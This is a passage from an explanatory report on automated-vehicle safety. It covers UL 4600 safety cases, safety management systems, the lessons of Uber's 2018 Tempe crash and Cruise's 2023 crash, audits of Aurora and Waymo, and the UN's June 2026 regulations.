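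The argument also has to stay valid after launch. UL 4600 requires developers to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim no longer holds in service, and to act when an indicator crosses its limit. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that developers often don't explain how an indicator relates to safety. They propose including that explanation in the argument and adding indicators to check that the first ones work as expected.

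### An illustration: a pedestrian crossing midblock

The table below is a simplified illustration, not an extract from UL 4600 or from any developer's safety case. It covers a driverless car with the ODD that Uber used in Tempe. The main claim is that the car's risk of hitting a pedestrian who crosses midblock is acceptably low. A real safety case would have to put a number on "acceptably low".

The time limit in the table comes from Uber's braking limits before the crash, which capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Braking at these limits from 45 mph, a car travels about 85 feet while deceleration builds to its maximum, then another 54 feet before it stops. At its original speed, it would cover the total of about 139 feet in 2.1 seconds. Processing time would add to the 2.1 seconds.

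| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where and how often people cross midblock | Pedestrian counts by place and time; reports from test crews | Crossings at places or times the counts missed |
| The car detects the pedestrian in time, by day and night | Miss and false alarm rates by distance, lighting, clothing and objects carried | Frequent misses of people pushing bicycles |
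| It predicts the crossing at least 2.1 seconds ahead | Closed-course tests, simulations and replays of recorded crossings | Software that forgets an object's path or never expects anyone to cross midblock |
| It steers around the pedestrian, or stops if it cannot | Tests with moving dummies at up to 45 mph | A rule that delays braking |
| The other four claims stay true in service | An indicator: the share of crossings predicted less than 2.1 seconds ahead | A share above the limit, or late predictions that the car does not record |

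The software in the Tempe car would have defeated the third and fourth sub-claims, and an engineer could have found this by reading the design. Crash records would have helped much less. The NTSB found no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch of road in the previous ten years, although a one-day count in June 2018 recorded 66 pedestrians there. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's cars in autonomous mode involved a car hitting a pedestrian.

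Uber's roughly 50,000 earlier runs of the 11.2-mile route would not have been enough evidence. They total about 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death rules out only death rates above about 536 per 100 million miles, nearly 490 times the 2025 average. The runs are even weaker evidence about this hazard, because only those on which somebody crossed midblock in front of the car tested the claim. Even on those runs, a safety driver who braked early could have hidden a failure.

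A safety case for the test programme would also have needed to claim that the safety driver would watch the road. Uber already had evidence against this claim, because its occasional video checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

### What conformance means

UL 4600 requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. The independent assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, according to Koopman's FAQ. This assessor can be an employee of the developer, though Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. A weakness of this division of work is that the independent assessor could confirm that every claim has evidence without judging whether the evidence is good.

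A company that conforms to UL 4600 receives no special certificate and need not announce that it conforms. Koopman said that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The assessment report describes how far the safety case meets the standard without disclosing the case's contents.

UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes, and conformance does not mean that a vehicle has passed a driving test. The standard standardises the safety argument, so two conforming vehicles could differ greatly in how well they drive. Koopman expects even an acceptably safe vehicle to have some crashes.

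### How it fits with the ISO standards

Developers usually combine UL 4600 with more specialised standards, such as ISO 26262, which covers hardware and software malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. The Tempe car's failure to predict the pedestrian's crossing falls mainly under ISO 21448, since the software did what its designers had specified.

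Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) argue in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* that these two standards are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. In their scheme, UL 4600 supplies the overall argument, which covers the vehicle, infrastructure and company processes, including safety culture. ISO/TS 5083 adds detail on design, verification and validation, with risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring after launch. The two overlap because ISO/TS 5083 has its own definition of a safety case.

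UL 4600 does not require a developer to use any of the ISO standards. Koopman's FAQ describes the standard as an umbrella, under which results from ISO 26262 work can serve as evidence. But meeting ISO 26262 would support only the safety case's claims about malfunctions.

### What developers publish and what auditors check

Uber ATG released its framework under a Creative Commons licence so other companies could reuse it. Aurora (2021), a developer of self-driving trucks, later published one for trucks and passenger cars. Its teams gather evidence for each claim, and Aurora assesses whether it is enough. Aurora (2025) said it had "closed" its safety case before it began driverless trucking that year. Beuse, who represented Uber on the UL panel, is now Aurora's chief safety officer.

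A framework shows which claims a company intends to support, but not whether it has supported them. Outsiders can read Aurora's framework and its public safety report, and Waymo's 2023 account of its method and its crash data, but the full cases and their evidence remain private. When a member of a system safety mailing list asked whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case, Ladkin (2025) replied "I don't know" in *Waymo cars coming to London*.

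Two recent audits give outsiders slightly more information. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited how it creates and manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed policies and interviewed staff over several months, and found that the programme followed AVSC's best practice on assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases. Waymo's announcement does not mention UL 4600, and the audit covered its processes rather than whether its cars are safe enough.

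The Aurora audit examined the evidence in more depth. Edge Case (formerly Edge Case Research) spent three months on the review and announced the result in June 2026. It assessed the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims it chose itself, using UL 4600 as one of its benchmarks. Edge Case concluded that the case was well structured and actively maintained. However, Aurora hired the firm, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says Urmson has no role in selecting projects or influencing reports.

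Neither announcement mentions any weaknesses found in the audits, so it is hard to judge how demanding the auditors were. More reviews are likely, since Torc, another self-driving truck developer, has hired Edge Case to assess its framework and its criteria for sufficient evidence.

UL 4600 does not require developers to disclose a safety case, and they can defend keeping it secret on the grounds that it contains proprietary designs. Protecting those designs is a reason to withhold the details from competitors, but a regulator could read them in confidence. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) more modestly suggests that regulators ask whether the case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors.

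### Bias and cost

Confirmation bias is a more basic problem than secrecy. People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may collect evidence for their claims and neglect evidence against them. UL 4600's prompts make it harder to overlook a hazard, but they do less to prevent weak arguments about the hazards they list. Performance indicators are a better safeguard because events on the road can show that a claim is wrong. They work only if the developer sets the limits in advance and acts when the vehicle exceeds them.

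The other common objection is the effort and cost of conforming. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists the effort of building and maintaining a safety case as an open problem, along with showing that the case is complete and explaining it to others. It suggests that automation could help. Koopman responds to the objection that people see a thick document and assume they must do everything in it, when "you only have to do the stuff that matters". UL charges developers no fee for conformance, and anyone can read the standard online for free.

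The larger expense is engineers' time, and it continues after launch. When the software, the vehicle or the ODD changes, they have to work out which claims the change affects and whether the old evidence still supports those claims.

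## Running a safety management system

A safety case stays valid only if somebody at the company notices when a claim stops being true and has the authority to act. A safety management system (SMS) assigns people that job. It manages risk across the whole organisation, so it also covers matters outside the vehicle's design, such as hiring, training and the number of people in a test car. The NTSB recommended an SMS directly to Uber, but did not do the same for J3018 or UL 4600.

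### The four parts and their origin

The NTSB used the version promoted by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. It has four parts:

- Safety policy sets out methods, responsibilities and the structure of the organisation.
- Safety risk management decides whether a hazard needs a new control or a change to an existing one.
- Safety assurance keeps checking whether the controls work and looks for new risks.
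- Safety promotion uses training and communication to build a good safety culture.

Suppose a developer wants to remove the second person from its test cars. The safety policy requires a named manager to approve the change. For risk management, the developer works out what the second person was preventing and what will prevent it now. Once the change takes effect, the developer measures whether drivers still watch the road, as part of assurance, and makes sure they know the new rules and how to report problems, as part of promotion. If attention gets worse, the developer returns the decision to risk management.

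Safety management systems (SMSs) are best known from aviation, but they did not originate there. *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (Wichner, Wishart et al., 2024) traces discussion of SMSs to the 1970s, when industrial technology was becoming too complex for regulators to supervise in detail. The chemical industry developed its own framework after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, and an international code for shipping followed in 1993. The International Civil Aviation Organization did not publish its first safety management manual until 2006. The FAA required SMSs at larger airlines in 2015 and extended the requirement in April 2024 to charter and commuter airlines, air tours and certain aircraft manufacturers. The NTSB (2024) welcomed the extension but asked for more.

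### What was missing at Uber

The NTSB found failings at Uber ATG in all four parts of a safety management system. Uber had begun to fix most of them by the time the board issued its report.

| Part | At the time of the crash | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | No company safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager | Separate safety department under an experienced manager |
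| Risk management | Too few backups for a system that Uber expected to fail | Volvo's braking left on; two people in each car |
| Assurance | Rare video checks, usually after somebody reported a driver | Gaze alarms that also alert a supervisor |
| Promotion | Phone rule in a general booklet that drivers did not sign | Separate phone policy, signed by each driver and repeated in refresher training |

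Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Holding both roles created a conflict of interest, because the manager who should have questioned the safety of moving to one person per car was probably also responsible for getting more cars on the road.

Three of Uber's decisions, taken together, show its failure of risk management most clearly. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking, suppressed its own system's hard braking and removed the second operator. Uber had a reason for each decision, but it had no safety department responsible for assessing their combined effect.

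Uber had some sensible policies but applied them unevenly. For example, its policy required a drug test before hiring, but it had not tested the driver in the crash. Its guidance on fatigue was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors to let tired drivers go home without punishment. Uber also encouraged drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, but that became less useful once most drivers worked alone.

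### Spot checks without a total

Uber's video checks, a form of safety assurance, caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Nobody could interpret that number, because Uber kept records only of checks that found an infraction and could not tell investigators how many it had done in total.

The two totals below are invented. For both, we assume that Uber picked trips at random and that each of the 18 drivers had one failed review.

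| Invented number of reviews | Share with a violation | 95% confidence interval | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% | Stop testing with one person per car, review every driver, and find out why the rule is failing |
| 5,000 | 0.36% | 0.23% to 0.57% | Deal with the individuals, look for patterns by shift or supervisor, and keep sampling |

The ranges are far apart, so the missing total matters far more than sampling error. Even the lower rate would deserve attention. If a fleet ran 80 shifts a day (also an invented figure), a driver would be on the phone during about two shifts a week at 0.36% and about seven a day at 9%.

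Knowing the total would not have been enough to estimate how common violations were, because Uber's checks were not random. Checking mainly after a report would make violations look more common than they were across all trips. It would also miss drivers nobody reported, such as the one in the Tempe crash.

A better scheme would not have needed many more staff. Uber's Tempe centre had 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors, so one random review per operator per week would have meant about 16 reviews a week for each supervisor. Suppose a driver watched videos on one shift in five. Over five months, roughly the time between the switch to single operators and the crash, monthly checks would have had a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching that driver. Weekly checks, about 21 in total, would have raised this to 99%. The calculation assumes that shifts are independent and that reviewers watch enough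 of the footage to notice.

Assurance also has to lead to action. Uber classed phone use while operating a car as a critical infraction that required dismissal, but it dismissed nine of the 18 drivers and retrained the other nine. Retraining may have been the right choice for some of them, but it departed from the policy. More seriously, Uber removed the second operator in the middle of this period and did not have the data to compare violation rates before and after, which would have been an obvious way to test whether the change was safe.

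### What happened to Uber's SMS

Uber changed its organisation as well as its cars. An outside review commissioned by the company recommended a safety management system, and Uber hired people with more than 20 years of experience in safety management to lead a new safety department. It moved the training and operational safety teams from operations into this department, making them independent of the engineers and test crews. It also let any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit.

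In May 2019 Uber told investigators that a full safety management system (SMS) would take four to five years and was expected to be complete by 2024. In recommendation H-19-52, issued that December, the NTSB was therefore asking Uber to complete a system it had already started. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reversed this order, reporting that Uber had implemented an aviation-style SMS following the board's recommendations.

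Uber had not finished its work on the SMS when it agreed in December 2020 to sell ATG to its competitor Aurora. The sale closed the following month. On 1 February 2021 the NTSB still listed H-19-52 as open with an acceptable response, meaning that it was satisfied with progress so far. The board closed the recommendation on 26 April 2024, more than three years after the sale. The NTSB page that records the closure mentions the acquisition but not how the board graded the outcome, so the closure is not evidence that ATG completed its SMS. The board may have used its category for recommendations overtaken by events, which covers cases such as a company going out of business.

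According to the same page, an SMS "would have addressed all the issues that presented a safety risk" during testing. This claim is too strong. An SMS would have given Uber a procedure for finding those issues and people responsible for fixing them, but those people could still have missed a fault such as software that did not retain a pedestrian's previous positions.

### Evidence that an SMS works

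Evidence on safety management systems (SMSs) from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Wichner and colleagues cite airline industry figures showing 44% fewer accidents in 2015–2023 than in 2005–2014, before SMS implementation. US chemical companies reported 282 process safety incidents in 2011 and 189 in 2022. In public transit, however, reportable safety events rose from 389 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2012 to 512 in 2021, even though agencies were adopting SMSs. Wichner and colleagues suspect that overlapping federal requirements made the systems harder to run.

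None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an SMS. The second airline period is a year shorter than the first, so if the 44% refers to total accidents, the annual fall is about 38%. That period also includes the pandemic, when airlines flew much less.

Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, made a similar argument in an interview with Aurora. US airlines carried six billion people over nine years from February 2009 without a passenger death, and Sumwalt credited them with setting a high standard through SMSs. The systems may well have helped, since some airlines had started them voluntarily, but the FAA did not require them at those airlines until 2015, about six years into that period.

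Boeing is a more worrying precedent for automated vehicles, because it also adopted an SMS voluntarily. It committed to one in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, and then had further safety and quality problems. Wichner and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily show a failure of SMS principles, and ask whether Boeing would have done better if the FAA had required an SMS from the start. It might have, but Boeing's record also means that a company's announcement of an SMS should not be very reassuring.

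A simpler argument for a safety management system is that a professionally run operator should be doing these things anyway, which is why Sumwalt has told aviation companies to forget the label. This seems right for the basics. For example, we don't need a controlled trial to conclude that Uber should have counted its video checks.

### Adapting the aviation model

Proposals for the industry appeared soon after the NTSB's report. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published a paper on SMSs for automated vehicles in December 2020, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium followed with a report in July 2021. Wichner and colleagues describe the industry's work as a positive response to advocacy by regulators and safety investigators. The link to the NTSB, and so indirectly to Tempe, is therefore clearer for this work than for J3018 or UL 4600.

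Wichner, of Waymo, and colleagues think these proposals borrow too heavily from aviation. An airline operates aircraft that another company has designed and built, whereas a robotaxi company may develop the software, modify the vehicle and run the service. It also recruits from car manufacturing, artificial intelligence and transport. An automotive engineer may know little about machine learning, a fleet manager may know little about either, and they may disagree even on what "safety" means. Wichner and colleagues want a framework that draws on several industries and covers the whole chain of suppliers and operators.

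They also criticise the consortium's report, since updated, for placing the system for reporting safety concerns under policy, when such reports are meant to find hazards, which is a job for risk management. They concede that hardly any company would leave out a reporting system because of this, but say that many small confusions make an SMS harder to run.

Their more important criticism is about safety culture. The FAA's regulation does not mention it, and the consortium treats it as a result of the other work instead of something to manage directly. The nuclear and chemical industries have defined a healthy safety culture, which gives managers something to check. The NTSB traced all three of Uber's contributing failures in the Tempe crash to safety culture, so a framework that leaves it to develop by itself has a serious gap.

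### Aurora and Cruise

Aurora's *Self Driving and SMS* (2021) describes the company's safety management system (SMS). Any employee can report a concern without retaliation, and each report goes through a five-step process. Staff can see the reports and their status on the company's internal site. A board of senior staff from different departments meets regularly to deal with active safety issues, and outside experts sit on a separate advisory board. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) still lists the SMS and the advisory board among the company's safeguards.

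These procedures are sensible, but describing them does not show how well they work. More useful evidence would include the number of concerns raised, how long Aurora took to resolve them, and how often a concern delayed a launch. Aurora also advised other companies that a broad internal audit programme could come later than reporting systems and safety committees. A new company cannot set up everything at once, but auditing is part of assurance, and because Uber's assurance was weak, nobody noticed that a driver was streaming television at work.

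Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had publicly described its safety management system before its most serious crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise published two outside reviews in January 2024. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with regulators. In meetings the next day, employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it but relied on a video to show it, and connection problems interrupted the playback. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators. California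 had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's SMS was not enough. Risk management should have considered what the car would do with a person underneath it. The failure to tell regulators is harder to blame on missing procedures, because employees had the information and did not pass it on. It looks more like the safety culture problem that Wichner and colleagues describe. Still, we cannot tell from one crash how many others the SMS prevented.

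### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two sets of requirements that make an SMS compulsory where governments apply them. Manufacturers must have an audited SMS covering the whole life of the automated driving system (UN News, 2026). They must also show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the duties also extend to suppliers, software developers and service providers.

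The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, which leaves room for judgement. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after launch and report critical and significant occurrences, and the vehicles must record safety data. This should make it harder for a company to neglect assurance, because someone outside the company will expect the results.

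The two texts have similar content but different legal force:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| How it works | Authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale | Each country writes the rules into its own law |
| Whom it binds | Parties that do not object or opt out | Nobody until a country adopts it |
| United States | Not a party | Party; supported the draft |

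Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). According to the United Nations (2026) notification, it takes effect on the date specified in its text for every party that has not given notice that it disagrees or does not intend to apply it. Governments have six months from notification to object, so the regulation cannot bind anyone before late December 2026.

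The Global Technical Regulation has no common start date. A country that votes for it must begin its own adoption process, but that process need not end in a rule. At a meeting in January 2026, the US delegate said the country was proud of the work and intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). US support therefore does not mean that American developers will have to run an SMS. China's delegate described a more detailed national regulation based on the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has asked for authority to draft amendments, so both texts may also change.

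These rules would not necessarily have covered Uber's car in Tempe. They deal mainly with vehicles that a manufacturer wants to put on the market, while Uber was testing a prototype with a safety driver. National and local rules still govern such tests.

There is also no good evidence that the crash led to them. Canada's delegate traced the work back a decade, to about two years before the crash. A closer precedent for the SMS requirement is the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, which already required manufacturers to have an SMS (EUR-Lex).
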